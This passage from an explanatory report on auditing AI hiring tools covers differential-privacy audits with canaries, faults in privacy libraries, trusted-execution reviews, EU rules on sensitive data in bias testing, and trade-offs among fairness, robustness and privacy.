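The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of adjustments to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that record. DP-SGD shrinks, or "clips", any gradient above a fixed size, adds up the gradients of a batch of records, and adds random noise in proportion to that size. Clipping limits how far Sofia's application can move the sum. This limit is called the sensitivity, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a movement of that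 size. The noise also makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups.

### From an attack to a bound on ε

A membership attack is a rule for looking at a model and answering "in" or "out". Let *S* be the set of models for which the rule gives the answer "in". If Sofia's application was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

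TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Because the definition applies to every set *S*, the bound applies to every attack, including ones not yet invented. Adversarial testing cannot establish this. Swapping the two datasets and counting the "out" answers also shows that the true negative rate is at most e^ε times the false negative rate, plus δ.

An auditor can rearrange the first bound to learn about ε from an attack:

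ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack on the hiring tool finds 30% of members, with false alarms for 1% of non-members. With δ near 0, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A vendor's claim that ε is 1 would then be false, because an ε of 1 limits any attack with that false alarm rate to finding about 2.7% of members. The result is consistent with a claimed ε of 8, but that is a weak guarantee, since by the second bound it would permit an attack that finds 99.97% of members at the same false alarm rate.

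The two rates are estimates, so the auditor needs a confidence interval. Suppose they come from 1,000 independent trials with the record in the data and 1,000 without it. The Clopper-Pearson method, an exact calculation for proportions, gives 95% confidence that the TPR is at least 27.2% and the FPR at most 1.83%. The auditor can then report that ε is at least ln(0.272/0.0183), or about 2.7. With 100 trials of each kind, the lower bound would be about 1.4, still enough to refute the claimed ε of 1.

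An auditor who tries several attacks and reports the most alarming result needs a stricter standard, because one attack may look successful by luck. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) describes an audit with five planted users. The audit divides a 5% allowance for error equally among the five users, then divides each user's 1% among four confidence bounds.

### A canary audit with many training runs

An auditor can plant records called canaries, which Jung and Szyller borrowed for their robustness tests, to know for certain what was in the training data. In the simplest audit, the auditor trains the model many times, with and without one canary, so that each model is an independent trial.

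Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method to refute a published guarantee. Other researchers had released code for training a model to read handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21 and a δ of 0.00001. The audit had five steps:

1. The auditors made a canary by giving a picture of a digit the wrong label and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. To choose the picture, they tried 25 candidates and trained 1,000 models with each.
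2. They trained another 2,000 models, half of them with the canary, to find the best rule for the attack. The rule was to answer "in" if the model's error on the canary was below 2.64.
3. They discarded all these models, so that their choices could not bias the result, and trained 100,000 new models without the canary and 100,000 with it.
4. They applied the rule. It answered "in" for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and for 174 of the others.
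5. They calculated confidence limits, which put the TPR above 4.49% and the FPR below 0.274%.

By the formula above, ε was greater than 2.79, over ten times the claimed value. Code that met the claim would have had less than a one in ten billion chance of producing such a result. The auditors traced the fault to a line that underestimated the sensitivity by a factor of 4,096, the batch size, so the code added far too little noise. The developers had based their claim on a mathematical proof, but the code did not satisfy the proof's assumptions. They accepted the finding and began fixing the fault.

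The attack missed 95% of the models trained on the canary, but it still refuted the guarantee because false alarms were much rarer than hits. The auditors used far more models than they needed, since 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence.

### A canary audit with one training run

The digit models took about half a minute each to train. Nobody could afford to train a large language model 1,000 times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to replace many models and one canary with one model and many canaries. An audit of the hiring tool might go like this:

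1. The auditor writes 2,000 fake applications and flips a coin for each to decide whether to put it in the training data.
2. The vendor trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores each canary by how closely the model's output matches its recorded label. The auditor guesses "in" for the 500 highest scores and "out" for the 500 lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips.

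Before anyone sees the model, the odds that a canary is in the data are even. If δ is 0, the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

The auditor's expected share of correct guesses can be at most 50% when ε is 0 and 73% when ε is 1. If the auditor gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right, an ε of 1 is not plausible, because it would allow at most about 731 correct guesses on average. With 95% confidence, ε is at least about 2.0. This calculation treats the guesses as independent, although all the canaries went into the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that it is still valid when δ is 0, but needs a correction when δ is larger.

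In their main experiment, the auditors could see every step of training. They found that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a proved upper limit of 4. The true value could have been anywhere between the two. A loose lower bound like this can miss serious faults, so later work has tried to tighten the bound.

One weakness of the 2023 method was its correction for δ, which grows with the number of canaries. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, found that with a δ of 0.01 it gave no meaningful result for more than 100 canaries. Their method avoids the correction and accounts for the auditor guessing only where the scores are most extreme, which should make those guesses more accurate than average. With enough canaries, its lower bound reached the true ε for some simple ways of adding noise.

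*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the canaries' numerical scores instead of reducing each one to a guess of "in" or "out". For an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the 2023 method and 4.7 for a later one. Suppose a vendor claims an ε of 4 but a bug makes the true value 8. If the methods performed as they did in this experiment, only the two later methods would give a bound above 4 and so expose the false claim. The new method needs white-box access to the training process, and its bound depends on the canaries' scores following a bell curve, which is a good approximation for DP-SGD but not for every kind of training.

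Canaries also interfere with one another. If two fake applications are very similar, putting one in the training data can make the other score as if it had been included too, so the auditor guesses wrongly. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to design canaries that each strongly affect their own score but have little effect on the others'. The method improved the attacks on three image datasets and reduced the computation needed to design canaries by up to a factor of 100.

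All these methods require somebody to put canaries into the training data, which an outsider can't do. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues propose an audit in which outsiders compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. For a language model, the first set might be old Wikipedia pages and the second set pages written after training. But the two sets may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. If the first set is books from before 2020 and the second is books from after 2023, an attacker can separate them by vocabulary without using the model, so a model that had learned nothing from any book would appear to leak.

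To correct for this, the auditor estimates how well someone could tell members from non-members using the texts alone, and counts only what the model adds. The correction works when the two sets overlap enough. If every member were a novel and every non-member a tax form, the texts alone would identify every member, and the auditor couldn't measure what the model adds. Cebere and colleagues obtained useful bounds with this correction for a small language model.

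### Faults in differential privacy libraries

Most developers use a library instead of writing their own privacy code, so a fault in one library can affect many systems. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb et al., February 2026) reported an audit of 12 open-source libraries that found 13 privacy violations.

Researchers ran each program on a small dataset and recorded the result of every step that added noise. They then ran it on a dataset that differed by one record, while forcing each of those steps to return the recorded result. Any other difference between the runs meant that private data had bypassed the noise. They also checked whether the values going into each noisy step differed by more than the program's stated sensitivity. This method requires access to the code, but it takes much less computation than training thousands of models and lets auditors identify the faulty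 step.

| Library and component | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, logistic regression | The code limits extreme values, then calculates with the original ones | One extreme record can overwhelm the noise |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | The code sets the noise from only the lower end of a variable's range | The noise can be too small |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Under some settings, the formula for the noise gives zero | The program releases exact values |
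| Private-PGM, JAM | The code assumes a sensitivity below the true value of 4 | The noise is too small |
| MOSTLY AI, numeric columns | Two steps each use the full ε, but the program counts only one | The true ε can be twice the reported one |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM | The code takes the range of values directly from the private data | One unusual person can visibly change the range |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | The code uses the exact number of training records | The size of the dataset leaks, which matters mainly when it is small |

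These are ordinary programming mistakes rather than failures of the theory. The original research code for JAM had the right sensitivity, and somebody apparently introduced the error when moving the code to a new package. One fault in SmartNoise SQL was not dangerous, because it only made the program report weaker privacy than it provided.

The auditors found no violations in the components they tested from OpenDP, Google Differential Privacy, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP. A fault could still appear with data they did not try. They also stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so the faulty implementations may contain more. They reported their findings to the maintainers and gave them 60 days to fix the faults before publishing the details.

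### What counts as one person's data

Readers can misunderstand what a correct ε protects. The definition above compares a dataset with and without one record. If Sofia sent five applications, removing all her data takes five such steps, so in general the guarantee for her as a person weakens to 5ε, with a larger δ. An auditor should check whether the vendor's ε covers one application or one applicant. *Canaries in the Bank* tests for the presence of a whole user.

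The definition also concerns whether a record is present, which may not be the secret. Suppose everyone knows that Sofia applied, and the attacker wants to know how the manager rated her. The relevant comparison is between two datasets that both include her application, but with different ratings. Getting from one to the other takes two steps, removing the old record and adding the new one. Applying the definition twice gives

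P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^(2ε) · P(*M*(*D*″) is in *S*) + (1 + e^ε)δ,

where *D*″ is the dataset with the other rating. A vendor who reports an ε of 4 for membership can therefore guarantee only 8 for the rating by this argument, although a more detailed analysis of the training method may give a better figure.

Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They replaced one record with a canary and tried to tell which of the two the model had been trained on. Their attacks revealed more than the ε reported for membership would allow, but stayed within the limit calculated for replacing a record. The software's guarantee held, but a reader concerned about ratings could easily have mistaken it for a stronger one.

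### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack with sound statistics disproves a claimed ε. If the attack fails, the result shows only that this attack did not work on these records, as in other adversarial tests. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their canary's failure to expose the flaw in the code would not have confirmed the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible record.

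The result can depend heavily on the attack. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing toolkit from Meta and reports results for two versions of one attack on image classifiers trained without differential privacy. Both compare the target with other models that the attacker trains. In the stronger version, some of those models are trained with the record in question and some without it. In the weaker version, all are trained without it. The estimated ε was 2.37 for the stronger attack and 1.11 for the weaker one. The weaker attack's AUC was only 0.53, barely better than guessing, so an auditor who ran only that attack might have concluded that the models leaked very little.

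The AUC is also a poor measure of the risk to individuals. Suppose an attacker can identify 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The AUC is then 0.505, which looks like excellent privacy, but in the hiring tool's data the attacker would have exposed 1,000 people. Auditors should report how many members an attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms.

An audit can miss a fault because of its statistical method. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an implementation that averaged the gradients before clipping them, which destroys the privacy guarantee. An audit that used the full trade-off between false alarms and missed members detected the fault, but audits that estimated ε and δ directly did not.

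Some defences do well in a simulated attack mainly because they remove the records used to test them. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a defence that filtered out about 75% of 500 canaries (pictures with deliberately wrong labels), and the lower bound on ε fell substantially. People with similarly odd records may really be safer, because the filter would remove their records too. But the result is little evidence that the defence protects people whose records look ordinary enough to stay in the data.

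Differential privacy is meant to protect even the most unusual person in the data, so planting a bizarre record, or canary, is a fair way to test it. Canary audits can still exaggerate the danger, because such records are atypical and the auditor may watch every step of training, while a real attacker usually sees only the finished product. An ε of 3 in such an audit does not mean that anyone has found Sofia. If the vendor claims only that typical applicants are safe from outsiders, the auditor could use realistic canaries and black-box access, and limit the conclusion to that claim.

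A failed attack is most reassuring when it accompanies a proof of differential privacy and a check of the code. The proof gives an upper bound on ε, and the attack gives a lower bound. Without differential privacy there is no upper bound, so a failed attack doesn't show how much a better one would reveal.

### Extraction tests and synthetic data

To test for extraction, an auditor tries to make a language model complete a text from its training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran this test on a Google model that they had trained further on emails from the energy company Enron. Another version of the model wrote the canaries, which are texts planted in the training data for the test, at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The canaries were odd enough for the trained model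 to memorise but still resembled emails.

The testers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, where a token is a word or part of a word, and asked for the next 10. They counted the answer as a success if it was within a few edits of the original. A model can sometimes complete "please let me know if you have any" without having seen the email, so they also tested canaries that they had kept out of the training data. Suppose the model completes 240 of the 3,000 canaries in the training data and 15 of the 3,000 kept out of it. Guesswork would then explain about 15 of the 240 successes, and the other 225 would be evidence of memorisation.

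Text that appears many times is easier to memorise, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting some canaries repeatedly. This tests whether the model protects a secret that appears in several people's records.

Some companies keep the model private and release only synthetic data, meaning invented records the model generates. A common test finds the synthetic records most similar to each canary and averages their similarity scores. It works well if the model copies whole passages, but a record can influence the synthetic data without any copying.

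Suppose Sofia is the only applicant who mentions falconry. It would appear in 10 of the model's 100,000 invented applications if hers were left out of the training data, but it appears in 40 when hers is included, each with a different person and story. None of the 40 looks much like Sofia's application, so the similarity scores barely change. The 30 extra mentions are still a clue that somebody like her was in the data, and her application would leave many such clues.

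Mitchell and colleagues look for these clues by training a second language model on the synthetic data and checking whether it gives a higher probability to canaries in the original training data than to those left out. Training combines many small shifts in the synthetic data that no comparison of single records would reveal. This test was considerably more sensitive than earlier ones, and it showed that an attacker with only the synthetic data could often tell which records were in the original training data and could reconstruct some text.

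Finding that no synthetic record closely resembles a real one is weak evidence of privacy. Training the model that generates the records with differential privacy provides stronger grounds. The guarantee then covers everything the model generates, because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken it unless that processing uses the private data again.

### Logs, retrieved documents and staff access

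The tests above measure what a model reveals about its training data. A working service also handles information that never enters training, which even a perfect ε for the training procedure would not protect. For example, recruiters might type notes about Sofia into the hiring tool, and the vendor's servers might log them. The tool might also retrieve her old applications from a database to answer a question, and the vendor's staff might be able to read that database.

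WhatsApp's Private Processing shows what an auditor has to examine. The service sends a user's messages to a language model on Meta's servers, for example to summarise them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that no other system, including Meta's own, be able to access the messages during processing. Meta therefore runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, secure hardware meant to keep out even the server's owner. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks an attestation, a cryptographic report on which software is running inside.

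Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of these. The system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement that the phone checks. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to run extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

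In another case, the attestation contained nothing to show it was new. An attacker who broke into one secure machine once could have saved its attestation and encryption keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received the messages of every user who connected to it. Less serious findings included sensitive data in logs on users' phones and a way to identify users by changing the encryption keys.

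A membership or extraction test would have found none of these faults, because they did not involve what the model had learned. Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the published report. A second firm, NCC Group, reviewed the service and listed 21 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

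Reviews like this also involve judging which leaks matter. NCC Group examined Private AI Compute, a similar service from Google, and found that the timing of network traffic could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from the system's many simultaneous users obscures the pattern.

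## How fairness, robustness and privacy affect one another

Suppose a vendor publishes three audit reports on the hiring tool. One auditor found that the tool selects groups at similar rates, another that it withstood a stated range of attacks, and a third that attackers could not tell whose applications were in the training data. A buyer can't conclude from these reports that the current tool is fair, resilient and private, because the vendor may have changed it between audits, and a change that improves one of these properties can worsen another.

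Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, noted that researchers had usually studied security and privacy separately, so nobody knew how a defence in one field affected the other. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed such side effects and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation cause them. They measure how much a model has memorised a record by comparing models trained with and without it. If the hiring tool reproduces Sofia's recorded rating 90% of the time when her application is in the training data and 30% of the time when it isn't, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. A defence may therefore expose individual records if it makes a model depend on them more, or hurt people whose records are unusual if it makes the model depend on individual records less.

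### Sensitive data for bias tests

An audit that compares selection rates by ethnicity needs data on applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that data. The restricted "special categories" include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, according to the list beside the AI Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor can compare men with women far more easily than one ethnic group with another.

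The AI Act makes an exception for bias testing, which originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 moved this exception to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July. The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

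- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
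- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two EU data protection bodies had asked for tight limits of this kind in January, as the National Law Review reported.

Read literally, the fourth condition stops a vendor from giving ethnicity records to an outside auditor, although Article 4a doesn't specify whether an auditor counts as another party. The auditor could write the test, let the vendor run it and receive only the totals, but would then have to trust the vendor to run it properly. The duty to delete the data may also prevent next year's auditor from rechecking this year's result.

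Totals can also identify people when a group is small, so a vendor might add random noise to the totals. Under differential privacy with an ε of 0.5, the usual noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. If the tool selected 90 of 200 women, this noise makes their selection rate uncertain by 1.4 percentage points. If it selected 9 of 20, the uncertainty is 14 points, which is enough to hide a serious gap or create a false one.

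### Estimating group membership

When nobody has recorded the applicants' ethnicity, an auditor can estimate it, although New York's rules forbid this. A common method combines surnames with neighbourhoods. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a certain group, so the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 1.5 to 1. If members of the group are twice as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds double to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

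Mistakes in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the tool selects 35% of 1,000 minority applicants and 50% of 1,000 others, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the auditor's method classifies 80% of each group correctly, the people labeled as minority are 800 minority applicants and 200 others, of whom the tool selected 280 + 100 = 380. Of the 1,000 labeled as others, the tool selected 400 + 70 = 470. The measured ratio is 380/470, or 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

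An auditor who knows the error rate can undo this. If *a* and *b* are the true selection rates of the two groups, the measured rates are

0.38 = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* and 0.47 = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*,

which gives *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.50 again.

The correction works only if the method's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, and a biased tool may respond to the same names the auditor relies on. Suppose the tool selects 30% of the 800 minority applicants with recognisable names and 50% of everyone else. The true ratio is 0.34/0.50 = 0.68, and the uncorrected estimate is also 0.68. The correction would change it to 0.52 and exaggerate the bias. To find out whether the correction is valid, the auditor needs the real ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants, and so must collect sensitive data after all. Data protection law may also treat the estimates as sensitive.

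Invented applications that differ only in the name avoid the privacy problem because they contain no real person's data. They show how the name affects the tool's output, but not how real applicants fare.

### What private training costs small groups

DP-SGD protects training records by clipping gradients and adding noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that this loss can fall mostly on small groups. The researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. The private version had an ε of 6.23.

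| Training | Accuracy on eights | Accuracy on twos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private | 77% | 98% |

Clipping without noise gave 93% on the eights, and so did noise without clipping. The large loss came only from the combination.

The sizes of the gradients help explain this. The model learned from batches of 256 pictures, each with two or three eights and about 28 of each other digit. Clipping limited each picture's gradient to a size of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in any direction. If all the gradients for a digit point the same way, their sum is up to 35 times the noise's standard deviation for a common digit, but only about three times for the eights.

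Clipping also shrank the eights' gradients more than those of the common digits. A model makes bigger errors on images it has not yet learned to classify, and bigger errors produce bigger gradients. During private training, the average gradient of the common digits fell to about 11, so clipping kept roughly a tenth of it. The eights' gradient was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, so clipping kept less than a hundredth. Training for longer did not close the gap and used up more of the privacy budget.

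Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses for darker-skinned faces, for tweets in African-American English and for rare classes of animals. But group size was not the only factor, since the private model did well on reptiles, which were relatively rare in the data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger loss in one experiment, 68 percentage points for the rare class against 7 for the common ones. On two datasets about people, however, the minority did not always lose more. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), attributes the unequal losses to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences in the features that identify each group.

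In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested private training on six datasets with an ε of 5. It significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups in four of them. Whether a gap widened also depended on the measure. In a dataset for predicting income, the gap between men and women widened in accuracy but not in AUC. The reverse was true of the gap between people with and without vision difficulties in a dataset for predicting employment.

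Earlier work had suggested that developers could avoid the problem by choosing training settings specifically for private training instead of reusing an ordinary model's. Demelius and colleagues found that this always improved overall accuracy but narrowed the accuracy gap in only two of the four affected datasets and removed it in one. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information. Two other remedies, separate clipping limits for each group and fairness constraints during training, require the developer to know who belongs to which group, which raises the problem of sensitive data again.

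*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the conflict is avoidable. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model on 14 million public pictures, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to chest X-rays. With an ε of 8, its AUC on one set of X-rays was 89.2%, compared with 90.0% for a non-private model. Differences in performance between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger on average than in the non-private model. A likely reason is that the model had already learned to recognise shapes and textures from the public pictures, so it had less to learn during the private training, when DP-SGD adds noise.

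This is encouraging, but an auditor still needs to check. The results for the smallest groups varied more, and Berrada and colleagues measured disparities in AUC, which can miss a gap in accuracy. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the public pictures, so a vendor who used scraped CVs in place of the pictures would protect only the applications used in the second step.

### Robust models can reveal more

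Song and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures, makes membership inference easier. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested the attack on pictures that were equally likely to come from inside or outside the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.7% of the time against an adversarially trained one. If a vendor had claimed an ε of 1 for both models, which allows at most 73% correct guesses, these results would have refuted the claim only for the adversarially trained model.

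The privacy attack on the robust model exploits training that keeps the model's answers stable when a training picture is altered slightly. This stability carries over poorly to new pictures. When pictures were altered to cause errors, the robust model labelled 96% of its training pictures correctly but only 47% of the others. An attacker can therefore alter a picture slightly and check whether the model's confidence stays high. If it does, the picture was probably in the training data.

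Models trained to withstand larger adversarial changes to their inputs leaked more about their training data. A membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given example was in the training data, was right 66.5% of the time when training covered changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, 72.4% for 4/255 and 75.7% for 8/255. Song and colleagues tested six defences, including three that provide certificates of robustness, and all six made membership inference easier.

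Model inversion is a different threat, in which an attacker with the weights of a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct a recognisable picture of a person in the training data. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trace this kind of leak to robust features, which are features that survive small changes to a picture, such as the shape of a nose. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern of pixels that helps the model identify someone but that people can't interpret. A model that relies on non-robust features therefore doesn't give an attacker the visible details needed to draw a recognisable face.

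Their experiments are evidence against memorisation as the explanation. When they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training picture, the attack still produced an image of the right person 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended model of similar accuracy trained on whole pictures. They also trained a model on randomly shuffled names, so that it could only memorise each picture, and reconstruction failed.

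To test whether non-robust features make a model more private, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They added a faint pattern to one person's picture that made the model identify it as someone else, then trained the model to give that second person's name. In a comparison of ten models, 6.5% of reconstructions succeeded against the five trained this way, compared with 84% against the other five. The five trained this way were also more vulnerable to small changes in the input.

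The model trained on shuffled names resisted reconstruction, but it gave the recorded name for 99.6% of its training pictures and for almost none of the others. Anyone could therefore have identified its training pictures by checking whether it gave the recorded names. An auditor shouldn't conclude that such a model is private in every sense because it resists reconstruction.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) extends the trade-off to defences that disrupt the attacker's search. Torp and colleagues had previously thought these defences were exempt. Smith, Torp and Breuer strengthened the attack by changing the quantity it optimises and making its steps ten times larger. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Another defended model leaked more under the stronger attack than an undefended model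 had under the standard one.

Measured leakage depended on both the attack and the evaluation model, a separate face-recognition model used to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person. For one adversarially trained model, the usual evaluation model recognised 43% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained evaluation model recognised 90% of the same pictures. With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluation model, a model's robustness predicted its leakage reasonably well, even for defences left out of the original analysis (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit).

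Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can reduce reconstruction without giving up robustness. Both papers study high-resolution image classifiers, mostly for faces, so neither gives a figure for a tool that reads job applications. Their findings are still a reason for an auditor of such a tool to repeat the privacy tests whenever the vendor makes it more resistant to attack.

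### How an average hides a weak group

Robust accuracy is an average, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose testers attack the hiring tool with 10,000 applications, 9,500 from the majority and 500 from a minority. If the tool scores 92% of the majority's applications correctly and 40% of the minority's, its overall robust accuracy is (8,740 + 200)/10,000, or 89.4%, which looks respectable.

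If the overall robust accuracy is *A* and the group's share of the test is *q*, the group's own figure could be as low as

(*A* − (1 − *q*))/*q*,

or zero if this is negative. With an overall figure of 95%, a group that makes up a fifth of the test must have at least 75%. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the limit is zero, so the tool could fail for every one of its members.

Small groups may be easier targets. Duddu and colleagues explain that models tend to memorise rare records, and that memorised records lie closer to the boundary between one answer and another. A smaller change to such a record would then be enough to change the model's answer. Only a test that attacks the tool using enough members of a small group can show whether that group is more vulnerable. A bias audit of ordinary applications could miss the problem, because the tool might treat small and large groups equally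 well until somebody attacks it.

### Three versions of the hiring tool

In a hypothetical example, the vendor builds three versions of the tool from the same 100,000 applications. It gives extra weight to records from under-represented groups in version A, trains version B on known attacks, and uses DP-SGD for version C. The figures below are invented, and the results that meet the auditors' criteria are in bold.

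| Version | Lowest impact ratio (at least 0.80) | Correct scores under attack (at least 85%) | Correct membership guesses (at most 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reweighted | **0.91** | 62% | 64% |
| B: trained on attacks | 0.76 | **88%** | 74% |
| C: private | 0.72 | 60% | **52%** |

The vendor sends version A to a fairness auditor in January, version B to a security firm in April and version C to a privacy specialist in July. All three report honestly that the tool passed. The vendor can then advertise a tool that "independent auditors found fair, resilient and private", although no version has all three properties.

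The three methods can interfere with one another when combined. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that developers can't directly give some records extra weight in DP-SGD, because doing so breaks its limit on each record's influence. A record with triple weight can move the model three times as far, so the vendor would need to add more noise, which could undo some of the benefit to the small group.

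### Testing one fixed version

The auditors can avoid this problem by testing the same version. The vendor would freeze the whole system, including the PDF software and the cut-off score, and publish a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Each auditor would check the hash before starting. The auditors would also report attack and privacy results by group where the groups are large enough, and repeat the fairness, robustness and privacy tests after any repair.

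Planted records complicate this. If a privacy auditor adds 2,000 fake applications to the training data, the resulting model differs slightly from one trained without them. The vendor can sell the model trained with the fake applications, after checking that they do not distort its scores. If it sells a model trained without them, the audit result is only indirect evidence about the product, as with robustness canaries.

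The auditors should also agree on how confident they need to be in the combined conclusion. If each of three findings has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

Under the EU's amended AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A vendor that switches to a different training method should therefore need a new assessment, if the switch counts as substantial. But developers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves, with no outside body. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

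The main objection to joint testing is its cost, since each repair would require three rounds of tests instead of one. Few people understand discrimination statistics, attacks on software and differential privacy equally well, so a single team on a fixed budget might do all three jobs badly. For example, a security specialist with 200 hours may find an attack that a generalist with 70 would miss.

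This is a good reason not to give one generalist all the work, but specialists can work separately on the same frozen version. Much of the extra work is also quick. If the testers already have 10,000 attacked applications and know the applicants' groups, they can calculate robust accuracy by group in minutes. After a small repair, the auditors could run a short set of tests for all three properties and save the full set for major releases.

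Privacy tests cost more to repeat when they require retraining a large model. For a low-stakes tool, it may be reasonable to skip them after minor changes, as long as the auditor states in the report which version the old result describes. If no version meets all three criteria, the vendor and the employer will have to decide which shortfall to accept. They can't make an informed choice from three certificates that each cover a different version.

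## What access an auditor needs

Auditors can examine only what the vendor makes available, even when they all test the same frozen version. For the hiring tool, access could range from a web page for submitting applications to a computer in the vendor's office that holds the training data. An auditor may have all the documents and none of the model's weights, or the reverse.

| Kind of access | For the hiring tool | What it lets an auditor do |
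|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Interview or rejection | Count decisions by group; attack by trial and error |
| Scores | The number from 0 to 100 | See how close each decision was |
| Activations | The model's intermediate results for an application | Look for information that the score leaves out |
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Run stronger attacks; train the model further |
| Training data | The 100,000 applications and ratings | Count groups; relabel a sample |
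| Documents, code and logs | Test reports, training code, records of use | Check what the company did; trace faults to their source |
| Staff | Engineers, testers and the people who compiled the data | Find out what the documents omit |

Writers disagree about where black-box access ends. Nasr and colleagues included numerical scores in it, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) put a model's probabilities and activations in an intermediate class called "grey-box". Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. The paper also introduced the term "outside-the-box" for access to data, documents and code.

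Auditors also need enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two Claude models got one week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

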